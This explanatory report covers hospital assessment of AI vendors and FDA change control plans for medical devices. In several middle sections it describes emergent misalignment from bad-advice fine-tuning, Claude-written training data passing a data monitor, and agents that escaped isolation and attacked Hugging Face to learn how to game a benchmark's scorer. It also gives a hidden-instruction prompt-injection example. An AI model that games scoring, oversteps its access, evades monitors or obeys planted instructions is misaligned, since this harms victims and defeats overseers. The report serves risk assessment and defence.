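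In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small open model OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before extra training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Afterward, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

However, few vendors would knowingly assemble a training set of bad answers, and diluting the bad answers seems to help a lot. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models that were further trained on half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Only one became significantly misaligned, in about 18% of its answers. A vendor that trained its summariser on several thousand real discharge letters, a few of them with mistakes, would probably not have this problem.

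Emergent misalignment may also be less mysterious than its name suggests. Before the harmful training, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close models' internal representations of 822 test prompts were to those of the training examples. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced the effect by about half.

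In principle, a vendor that trains an open model could estimate before training where the damage would appear. A vendor that uses a developer's training service usually cannot look inside the model, and the hospital has neither the model nor the training data.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that regression testing on summaries is a poor way to find this fault. For training sets of bad advice, open-ended prompts tended to be closest to the training data. Summarising a letter leaves a model little freedom, so it may be one of the last tasks where the fault appears. The summaries could pass every test while the same model gave dangerous replies to patients' questions in another of the vendor's products.

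### What a certificate for data screening would miss

Developers screen training data for harmful content, partly to prevent such effects. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of one kind of screen. They had Claude write training examples meant to make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor. The monitor closely resembled the ones Anthropic runs on its real training data. Claude could practise against it, and succeeded with enough attempts.

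The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and it has other defences besides screening. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think harmful data often gets past the monitor by chance, but it shows that data can pass such a screen and still cause the harm the screen is meant to prevent.

A buyer cannot conclude from a process certificate that the resulting model is aligned. Suppose an auditor working to ISO 42001, the AI management standard, examined how a developer controlled its training data. The auditor could confirm that the developer had a written procedure, ran its monitor on every batch and removed whatever the monitor caught. If the data resembled Claude's, those findings would be correct, but the trained model would still be misaligned.

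The certificate would still have some value, since a developer with no screen would presumably let more harmful data through. But the hospital should also ask what the developer tested after training and what the results were. Testing the finished model can reveal a fault even when the screen missed the data that caused it. The vendor should answer the same question if it trained the model further.

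### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI system acting on its own had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models. It did not know which model had carried out the attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

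The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark in which models must exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the benchmark was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program.

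The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators also had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. Their central figures are still hard to dismiss, because the investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

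No vendor assessment of an AI product could have warned Hugging Face, because the attack did not come through anything the company had bought. The main model involved was an internal OpenAI model not offered to customers, so no buyer could have sent a questionnaire about it.

Ordinary security assessment was more relevant. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and they got in with a malicious dataset that made the company's software run their code. A good security review might have found either weakness, whoever the attacker was. For Hugging Face's customers, this was a breach at a supplier, which vendor frameworks have always covered. The company advised customers to replace their access tokens, and those that kept a list of their tokens could do so quickly.

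Anthropic has had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Staff discovered the gap while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which is a small piece of evidence for letting outsiders examine developers directly.

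### Limiting what a product can reach

A buyer may not need to foresee an ability if the product gives the model no way to use it. The letter summariser can receive one letter and return one summary. If it has no passwords, no internet connection and no access to other records, even a model that is very good at hacking has nothing to attack from inside the hospital. Security engineers call this least privilege, the practice of giving each program only the access its job requires.

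Permissions are also much easier to assess than abilities. The hospital's security staff can list everything the product's account may open or change, and then test whether it can open or change anything else. Assessing permissions fits the OCC's advice to rate an AI use by its possible consequences. The table shows how the possible damage would grow if the vendor kept adding functions to the summariser.

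| What the product may do | What an unforeseen ability or fault could cause | A limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Read one letter and draft a summary | A misleading summary | A doctor approves it before it goes out |
| Open the same patient's record | Disclosure of private details that the letter left out | Access only to the medicines and allergies |
| Search every patient's record | Disclosure of any patient's details | Access to one patient at a time, with a log |
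| Send emails and change appointments | Records sent outside the hospital, or cancelled treatment | Approved addresses only, and a person confirms each change |

In the first row, permission limits deal with nearly all the harm that an unexpected ability could cause. They don't stop a summary from leaving out a medicine, because the product is permitted to write summaries, so the hospital still needs its test letters to check for such omissions. The hospital also can't set permissions on the vendor's or the developer's servers, where copies of the letters may be stored, so it has to rely on contracts and security reports for those.

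Limits are less dependable for agents, which need tools and access to be useful. A permission may allow more than the person who granted it realised. OpenAI's agents needed only their minimal access for installing software packages to exchange messages through a shared package store. The store's makers had not designed it to keep users apart. Anthropic's models reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured a system. Both companies employ more security specialists than a hospital does, but they were also testing highly capable hacking agents, which are much harder to contain than a program that returns text.

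Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A hospital that buys an agent therefore needs a list of the agent's permissions and evidence of how the agent behaves when a task turns out to be impossible.

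Limits inside the hospital's network also give some protection against models that other people run. The intruder at Hugging Face collected credentials on one machine and used them to move into several other clusters over a weekend. If each credential works on only one system, an intruder has to break into each system separately, and the hospital has more time to notice the intrusion.

Vendors will keep asking for wider access, because a summariser that can also book the follow-up appointment is a better product. The hospital should reopen its assessment whenever it grants such a request, even if the model has not changed. It will at least probably know about these changes, since its staff usually have to approve the access.

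## Whether an assessment can cover misuse

Limits on what a product can access also limit how people can deliberately misuse it. If the letter summariser handles only one letter at a time, a hospital employee can't use it to look up a famous patient. But many people who misuse AI models don't work for the hospital, and some never use its products.

Defenders of existing vendor frameworks reply that buyers already have the tools they need. Acceptable-use terms forbid harmful uses, access control determines who can do what, and logs record what each person did. The strength of this reply depends on who is misusing the model.

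| Kind of misuse | Who suffers | Who can prevent it | Nearest standard vendor question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's staff misuse the summariser | Patients, and the hospital that answers for them | Mainly the hospital | Can we restrict each user's access, and do you log what users do? |
| An outsider hides instructions in a document that the summariser processes | Patients and the hospital | The vendor and the developer, with some help from the hospital | How have you tested the product against hidden instructions? (Only in questionnaires extended for AI) |
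| Strangers use the same model to attack the hospital, its suppliers or anyone else | Any organisation or person they choose | The developer, if it runs the model itself, and the target's own security staff | None about the model, though ordinary security questions cover suppliers' defences |

### Misuse by the hospital's own staff

The usual tools work well against misuse by employees, because the hospital knows who they are and can discipline them. Suppose the vendor lets the summariser search all patient records, and a receptionist asks it to summarise a neighbour's. The developer would see an ordinary medical request. Only the hospital knows that the receptionist has no reason to read that record, and a log of who opened which records would reveal the misuse. Hospitals had this problem long before they bought AI, and ordinary vendor questions about user accounts and logs deal with it.

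But logs can conflict with privacy, and many buyers prefer suppliers that keep none of their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so the company can detect it only by storing traffic for a time and comparing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all business customers' traffic with the model for 30 days, even when they reached it through another company's cloud. If a vendor using Fable 5 had told the hospital that nobody kept copies of its letters, the vendor would have had to correct that answer.

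Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept. In September, Anthropic announced a system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Its automated monitoring sends any signs of serious misuse to the customer, whose staff review them. This suits a bank that uses the model directly, but the hospital would need a contract clause requiring its vendor to pass the warnings on.

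### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives the vendor's instructions and the letter as one sequence of text, and it can mistake part of the letter for an instruction. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this mistake. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions prompt injection among the methods of opportunistic criminals.

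Suppose a patient gives the ward a document from another clinic, and staff attach it to the discharge letter. The document contains an instruction to the model, in white type that is invisible on the page, to list a strong painkiller among the patient's regular medicines. If the model complies, the family doctor may prescribe the painkiller. The log would show an authorised employee processing an ordinary letter. The hospital's acceptable-use terms would not help much either, since the patient never agreed to them.

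Access control limits the damage, but a false summary can still do harm. Even an automatic comparison of the medicines in the letter and the summary might miss the painkiller, because it appears in both. The hospital would do better to check the summary against its own prescribing record, which the patient can't edit.

The vendor can also include documents with planted instructions in its regression tests, though an attacker can always try a trick that the tests don't cover.

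### Strangers with the same model

Developers' reports show that this kind of misuse is common enough to take seriously. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams and covert influence operations.

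Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into rival models. One suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

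These figures don't show how common misuse is. The 67.3% is a share of accounts already banned for cyber activity, not of all users, and Anthropic describes its September cases as notable and novel rather than typical. Developers also see only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers increasingly seemed to be using several AI models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says they may use different models at different points in one operation.

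Vendor frameworks mostly cover harm to the buyer's own data and service. The talks behind Anthropic's September system give some idea of what large buyers care about. More than 100 customers took part, and a group of big banks wanted to settle who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. Because the talks began with a dispute over data storage, buyers probably seemed more concerned about it, relative to other risks, than they usually are. A bank could get good answers to all these questions and still not learn whether criminals were using the model against other people.

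This gap has a reasonable defence. A vendor assessment helps a buyer decide whether to buy, and refusing a summariser would not make the hospital safer from attacks by strangers, who will have the model either way. On this view, the hospital's security team and regulators should handle those attacks, and adding them to a vendor questionnaire would only make it longer.

The defence is mostly right, but it leaves out attacks that come through suppliers. The software provider's 200 customers lost data because the provider's defences were weak, and ordinary security questions are meant to find such weaknesses. Criminals in the same group of cases also stole AI access keys from a victim's software vendors. These keys work like passwords and let a program send requests to the AI developer on a customer's account. The thieves used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including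 a French retail chain.

The summariser's vendor has a key like that. If somebody stole it, the attacks would appear to come from the vendor, and the developer might suspend the account, leaving the hospital without its summaries. The hospital can ask how the vendor stores its keys, whether it limits spending on each one, and how soon it would notice a jump in use. Access control and logs help somewhat, but they protect only the vendor's account. Nothing the hospital or the vendor writes into a contract can stop attackers who open their own accounts.

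### Safeguards that change the product

Strangers who misuse a model can also affect the hospital indirectly, because developers change their products to stop them. Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic added safety classifiers to Fable 5 so that it could sell the model to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. The same happens if a request looks like part of an attempt to copy the model. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would flag some harmless requests.

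Over the next two months the company changed these safeguards repeatedly while the model kept its name.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a legitimate customer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched with the classifiers | Opus 4.8 answered some requests |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspended the model after a US government order | No service |
| 1 July | The model returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Opus 4.8 answered more routine coding and debugging requests |
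| 7 August | Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, and the weaker model was now Claude Opus 5 | About 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model |

Anthropic's early data showed that the classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average is a poor guide for a hospital. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the launch version blocked almost all biology queries, and the August update was meant to help with everyday tasks such as interpreting lab results. If the vendor had built the summariser on Fable 5 in June, Opus 4.8 might have written a large share of the summaries. Toxicology remained restricted after August, so a letter about a poisoning could still have gone to the weaker model.

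Programmers noticed the July change quickly. The blog rentierdigital reports that a benchmark project called BridgeMind repeated its tests the day after the model returned, and the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The safeguards had sent 9 of the 12 tasks to Opus 4.8, and BridgeMind scored each of those as zero, so Fable 5 had not become that much worse at debugging. A customer might have found some of Opus 4.8's answers good, but they would not have come from the model the customer had tested.

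Pinning the model version would not have prevented any of this, because the classifiers run outside the model. Hyrax (2026), a software company, points out that if a buyer's policy approves Fable 5 by name, an answer from Opus 4.8 may break the policy even if it is just as good. The hospital's file for each version should therefore also name the fallback model, and the vendor should run the test letters on both. The developer sends its notice to the vendor's software, so the hospital will see it only if the vendor displays it or keeps a count.

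Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard that made its answers less effective on requests about developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback, and Willison records that it apologised and said it had made the wrong tradeoff. Discharge letters would not have triggered the safeguard, but it shows that a developer can deliberately weaken some answers without telling the customer. A buyer's own tests would almost never detect a change that affects 0.03% of requests.

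The June suspension of Fable 5 is a different problem for buyers. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The US government then ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users for 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique exposed no unusual abilities, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. A vendor that depended on Fable 5 would have had to switch models the day access ended, without time to test the replacement. Existing frameworks can cover this risk if the buyer asks for a contingency plan that names a second model and the vendor has already tested that model.

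The safeguards probably reduced misuse. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a general way to bypass them. Anthropic's September report also records no malicious use of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one attempt to copy their abilities. However, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two months of the period covered, so the report is weak evidence. The hospital, like any other potential target of criminals, benefits a little from the safeguards, but it also has to cope with the changes they cause.

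### Removing a skill from a model with public weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on classifiers, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, therefore tried to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, which had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in later training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

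Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which gives a model up to three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working attack. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version released in October 2026 solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

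If a buyer asked whether Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training, Moonshot could truthfully say yes, but the buyer would need the test scores to see how little this changed. The risk also depends on which other models attackers can download. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so reducing Kimi's hacking ability further might have sent attackers to another model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check old software that seldom gets a security review.

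Removing training data may mean that classifiers reroute fewer of customers' requests. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards send requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5's do. Presumably, a developer can let more requests through when its model is less dangerous.

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November. The company can't take back the copies people have downloaded, and it has no account to ban if somebody uses one for an attack. Such attacks won't appear in its records either, so misuse reports like Anthropic's and OpenAI's are bound to miss much of what people do with models with public weights. Users can also strip out whatever safeguards remain, as Forkast notes. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive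 hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed reports the testers' conclusion that the model, if directed and given initial network access, could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, a description that would fit many small suppliers to a hospital.

Public weights benefit a buyer's own product because the vendor can keep one version indefinitely, no outside classifier will reroute the letters, and the letters can stay on machines that the vendor or the hospital controls. But the vendor has to do the monitoring that a developer would otherwise do, so the hospital should ask who looks for misuse, what filters run around the model and who updates them. If Moonshot later published a version with better safeguards, the vendor would have to test and install it, and attackers could still use the old one.

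## How predetermined change control plans work for medical devices

A hospital that buys an AI tool has to reassess it after every update or accept some updates without reassessment. Medical regulators had less choice, because the law did not let them accept significant updates that way.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device in the form the maker submitted. Most devices that need authorisation go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate). New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. Once a device has 510(k) clearance, its maker must apply again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The threshold is lower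 for devices with premarket approval, where almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a further application.

These rules suit a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years. But suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans, and its customers send it thousands of new scans a month. Retraining on those scans would probably make the software more accurate overall but might make it worse for some patients, so the company would have to return to the FDA for review each time it retrained the model. Otherwise, it would have to keep the version the FDA reviewed and give up the improvement. If the model learned continuously, no regulator could review every adjustment.

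In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (Science, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues called this the "update problem". They wanted regulators to focus less on having makers plan future changes and more on continuously monitoring the risks of algorithms in use. A locked model can still lose accuracy through data drift as scanners, treatments and patients change, and the lock then prevents the maker from correcting it quickly.

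### From a discussion paper to a law

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on software that keeps learning. It said such software had prompted it to "reimagine an approach to premarket review". It proposed letting a maker submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its device. The plan would list the changes the maker expected to make and the tests each would have to pass. The FDA would review the device and the plan together, and the maker could then make those changes without applying again.

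The FDA began accepting plans before Congress had explicitly authorised them, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. One of the first was for Caption Guidance, which the agency authorised in February 2020. The software helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

Congress added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices in December 2022. Under this section, a maker does not need a new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The FDA may require a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes. The section applies to many kinds of devices, with or without AI.

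The FDA drafted guidance for machine learning devices in April 2023 and finalized it on 4 December 2024. The final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), covers all devices that use AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray found it largely consistent with the draft, although the FDA had become slightly more flexible about changes to what a device is for. The FDA refused manufacturers' request to submit their first plan through the Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a manufacturer's own device. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

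The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, a date given by the law firm Knobbe Martens. *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a newsletter from the consultancy The FDA Group, reports that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies. The December text had cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from a 2023 executive order. The reissue seems to have left the mechanism largely unchanged. The agency's summary of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three-part plan, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes rules on labelling and enforcement that match the December ones.

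### What the maker plans to change

A plan begins with the description of modifications, which FDA slides summarise as "what" the maker intends the algorithm to become as it learns. The maker lists each change, the reason for it, and what the changed device should be able to do.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A promise to retrain the stroke software on scans from the same types of scanner and raise its sensitivity (the share of real strokes it catches) from 88% to at least 91% would come much closer to this than a vague promise to improve it. The maker can also plan to add new inputs, such as images from another company's scanner or the patient's age, or to adapt the device to a group of patients whom the authorisation already covers but for whom the maker previously had too little data.

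The maker must state how each change will reach the device. In a manual change, a person helps make, review or approve the change. In an automatic change, software alters the model without human involvement, a process the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency will consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that makers limit how far the software may alter itself.

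The plans were originally created for automatic changes. But in November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to MedTech Dive. The agency had authorised plans under all three application routes, so makers were apparently using them for updates that people control.

The maker also has to say whether a change will be global, with every customer receiving the same update, or local, with different versions for different hospitals or even individual patients. For a local change, the maker should describe the conditions that justify a separate version. A hospital with unusual patients might be better off with its own version, but it would then learn less from other hospitals' experience about how the device performs.

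Finally, the maker should say how often it expects to update the device, which could be once a year or less for a mostly locked model, or continuously for one that learns in use.

### How the maker tests each change

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release the changes. It has four components.

The first is data management. The maker uses training data to build the model, tuning data to choose between versions, and test data to measure how well the chosen version performs. In the protocol, the maker explains where new data will come from, whether they represent the patients who will use the device, and how it will decide the right answer for each case. If doctors decide it, the FDA wants to know how many there are, their qualifications, and how they settle disagreements. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should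 generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The FDA also asks makers that reuse a test set how they will stop developers from fitting the model to it.

Under retraining practices, the maker identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a fixed date or an observed drift in the data. The maker also has to justify each planned change to the model's architecture, such as adding layers to a neural network.

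Performance evaluation covers the study design, measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The maker compares each new version with the last one and with the original device. Comparing it with the original can reveal small losses that have added up. If each version could be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity by ten points without any update failing. A two-point limit measured from the original would prevent this cumulative loss. The maker should also test the whole device, since a change to one function may affect another.

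The last component, update procedures, covers how the maker will install a change, inform and train users, and watch for problems afterwards. In an appendix, the FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for returning devices to a previous version. It also asks whether users can read the new labelling before an update or opt out of the update. These questions are prompts, and a plan does not have to give a hospital either option.

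The maker can use a table to link each planned change to the methods that will support it, so a reviewer can easily spot a change that has no test.

The third part of the plan is the impact assessment. For each change, the maker compares the altered device with the original, weighs the benefits against the risks, including unintended bias, and explains how the tests will control those risks. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Suppose the maker of a heart monitor plans to retrain its model to ignore harmless signals and to add support for a cheaper sensor. Each change might pass its own test, but if the cheaper sensor produces noisier readings, the retrained model might mistake signs of real trouble for the harmless signals it has learned to ignore.

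### An example from intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data so that it raises fewer false alarms. To release the new version, the maker must show that the false alarm rate has fallen significantly and that sensitivity remains within a fixed margin of the original device's.

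The second requirement is a non-inferiority test. If $\hat{s}_0$ is the measured sensitivity of the original device, $\hat{s}_1$ that of the new version, and $\delta$ the margin, a common form of the test is

$$(\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_0) - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} > -\delta,$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance could have moved it. The maker therefore has to show that even a pessimistic estimate of the loss is smaller than the margin.

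The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original device caught 90% of episodes, the new version catches 89.5%, and the margin is three points. If the maker tested each version on a separate sample of 1,000 episodes, the pessimistic estimate would be a loss of about 3.2 points, and the new version would fail. With 1,500 episodes per version, the estimate would be about 2.7 points, and the same measured result would pass. A maker that tests too little therefore can't release the change. By contrast, if a buyer only checks whether the two versions differ significantly, a smaller test makes the new version more likely to seem fine.

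In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria. The maker updates the labelling, tells users, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

In the second scenario, retraining leaves the sensitivity and the false alarm rate unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but needs a new application to do so, because the plan included no methods for testing predictions and the new claim could significantly affect safety.

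The second scenario is a small example of an emergent capability, and the plan handles it sensibly once the maker notices it. A harder case would be a model that met both of the plan's criteria but had also learned, unnoticed, to predict episodes. The planned tests might not reveal this because they measure false alarms and missed episodes. The maker could then release the model in good faith, and nurses might hear some alarms earlier than they expected.

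The table shows how the FDA draws the line in some of its other examples.

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses images of skin lesions for a primary care provider | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Using images from a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
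| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, at the sites where this applies | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Ultrasound software that highlights possible shoulder abnormalities | Retraining that significantly improves accuracy | Claiming better performance in a group of children that the plan did not mention |
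| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and support for more X-ray machines | Also detecting air around a collapsed lung |

The ventilator maker needs a new application even though the plan listed its change, because it did not measure the result as it had promised. The feeding tube software detected collapsed lungs as accurately as misplaced tubes, using the same set of images, but the plan had not included detecting collapsed lungs.

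### What a plan cannot include

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, meaning its general purpose. The device must usually also stay within its indications for use, which specify the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA thinks it is difficult to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe for most new indications. It allows limited exceptions, such as a change specifying that doctors can use the device with an additional component.

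A change that suits one device may be too risky for another, and the FDA says that some changes may not belong in a plan for any device. A maker doesn't need a plan for a change too small to require an application and can make the change and document it.

A maker generally needs a new application to change its plan, because otherwise it could choose easier tests after seeing the results. It can use a Special 510(k) for some revisions, but not to establish a plan. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan during the original review, the maker can withdraw it and still obtain authorisation for the device.

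Section 515C also prevents updates from gradually lowering the standard for later products. A maker whose 510(k) application names a predicate with a plan must compare its device with the predicate before any changes under that plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

### What users learn about changes

The FDA recommends that the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. When the maker releases a change, it should update the labelling to describe what it changed, the data it used, how the device now performs and how it will inform users. The labelling should not mention changes the maker has planned but not yet made, because users might think their version already includes them.

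The agency also recommends that the public summary of each authorised device outline the planned changes, the tests and the performance needed to pass them. A hospital could therefore read the acceptance criteria before buying the device, which it can rarely do with ordinary software. But makers may leave out trade secrets, and a summary may not have enough detail for the hospital to repeat a test.

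### Failed tests and departures from the plan

The plan should commit the maker to recording any test failure it cannot resolve and to withholding the change. Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that the FDA added the word "unresolvable" in the final guidance. The maker may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, say, somebody mislabelled the test images. But the maker judges the cause of its own failure, and each new attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

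A maker probably needs to submit a new application before releasing a significant change outside its plan. If it releases the change without one, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, which makes it illegal to ship between states. The FDA can ask a court to have the devices seized or to order the maker to stop. A maker can drop a planned change, or apply for separate authorisation instead, without breaking the plan.

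These penalties are much stronger than a vendor's usual liability for breaking a contract, but the FDA has to find the violation first. The maker decides whether a change fits the plan and keeps the evidence in its own records. If it later applies to make another change, it should summarise the updates it has already released, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The FDA therefore relies largely on inspections, reports of harm and the maker's own monitoring to find violations.

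The FDA can refuse a plan from a maker with serious faults in its quality system, which gives makers a reason to keep good records. But the agency may have fewer people to check those records. According to a 2025 ProPublica analysis cited by the FDA Group, the FDA's device centre had lost more than 20% of its staff and its inspections office 16% since the start of the Trump administration.

### How far other regulators have followed

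In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five joint principles for plans covering machine learning devices. *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices*, by Medmarc, which insures device makers, dates them to August 2025, when the FDA reissued its own guidance. The principles are that a plan should be focused and bounded, be based on risk, be supported by evidence, be transparent, and take account of the product's whole life. They are too general for a maker to judge from them whether a regulator would accept a particular change.

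On 6 August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators coordinate their rules, finished a longer document, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It uses the same five principles and essentially the same three parts as the FDA, but extends them to all software that counts as a medical device, whether or not it uses AI. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, most countries outside the US still have no explicit guidance on plans for other devices. The FDA drafted such guidance in August 2024. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finalising guidance on predetermined plans among the device centre's priorities for 2026, presumably referring to that draft.

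The IMDRF document is more specific than the joint principles about acceptance criteria. It says the criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The last requirement rules out a change that improves a score without helping patients. The forum also wants makers to keep monitoring the cumulative effect of their changes and to confirm that the evidence still supports the device's intended use. This partly provides the continuous monitoring that Babic and colleagues wanted.

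The forum also acknowledges that a plan takes longer to prepare and review than an ordinary application, and may delay a product's launch. A maker can avoid that delay by launching without a plan and submitting one with its first significant change. Ropes & Gray doubted in 2024 whether the early work would always lead to faster updates. It also worried that the FDA's reliance on private advice to individual makers could produce inconsistent answers and discourage some companies from proposing plans.

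Regulators do not have to adopt the IMDRF document, and the forum acknowledges that some may not accept plans at all. Others may not permit local changes, or may set a different threshold for when a change needs a new application. Carvalho (2025) describes certification under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation as rigorous, and reports an awareness that the current law has limitations. The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to the US plans. Under Article 43, if a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that its maker specified in advance and included in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

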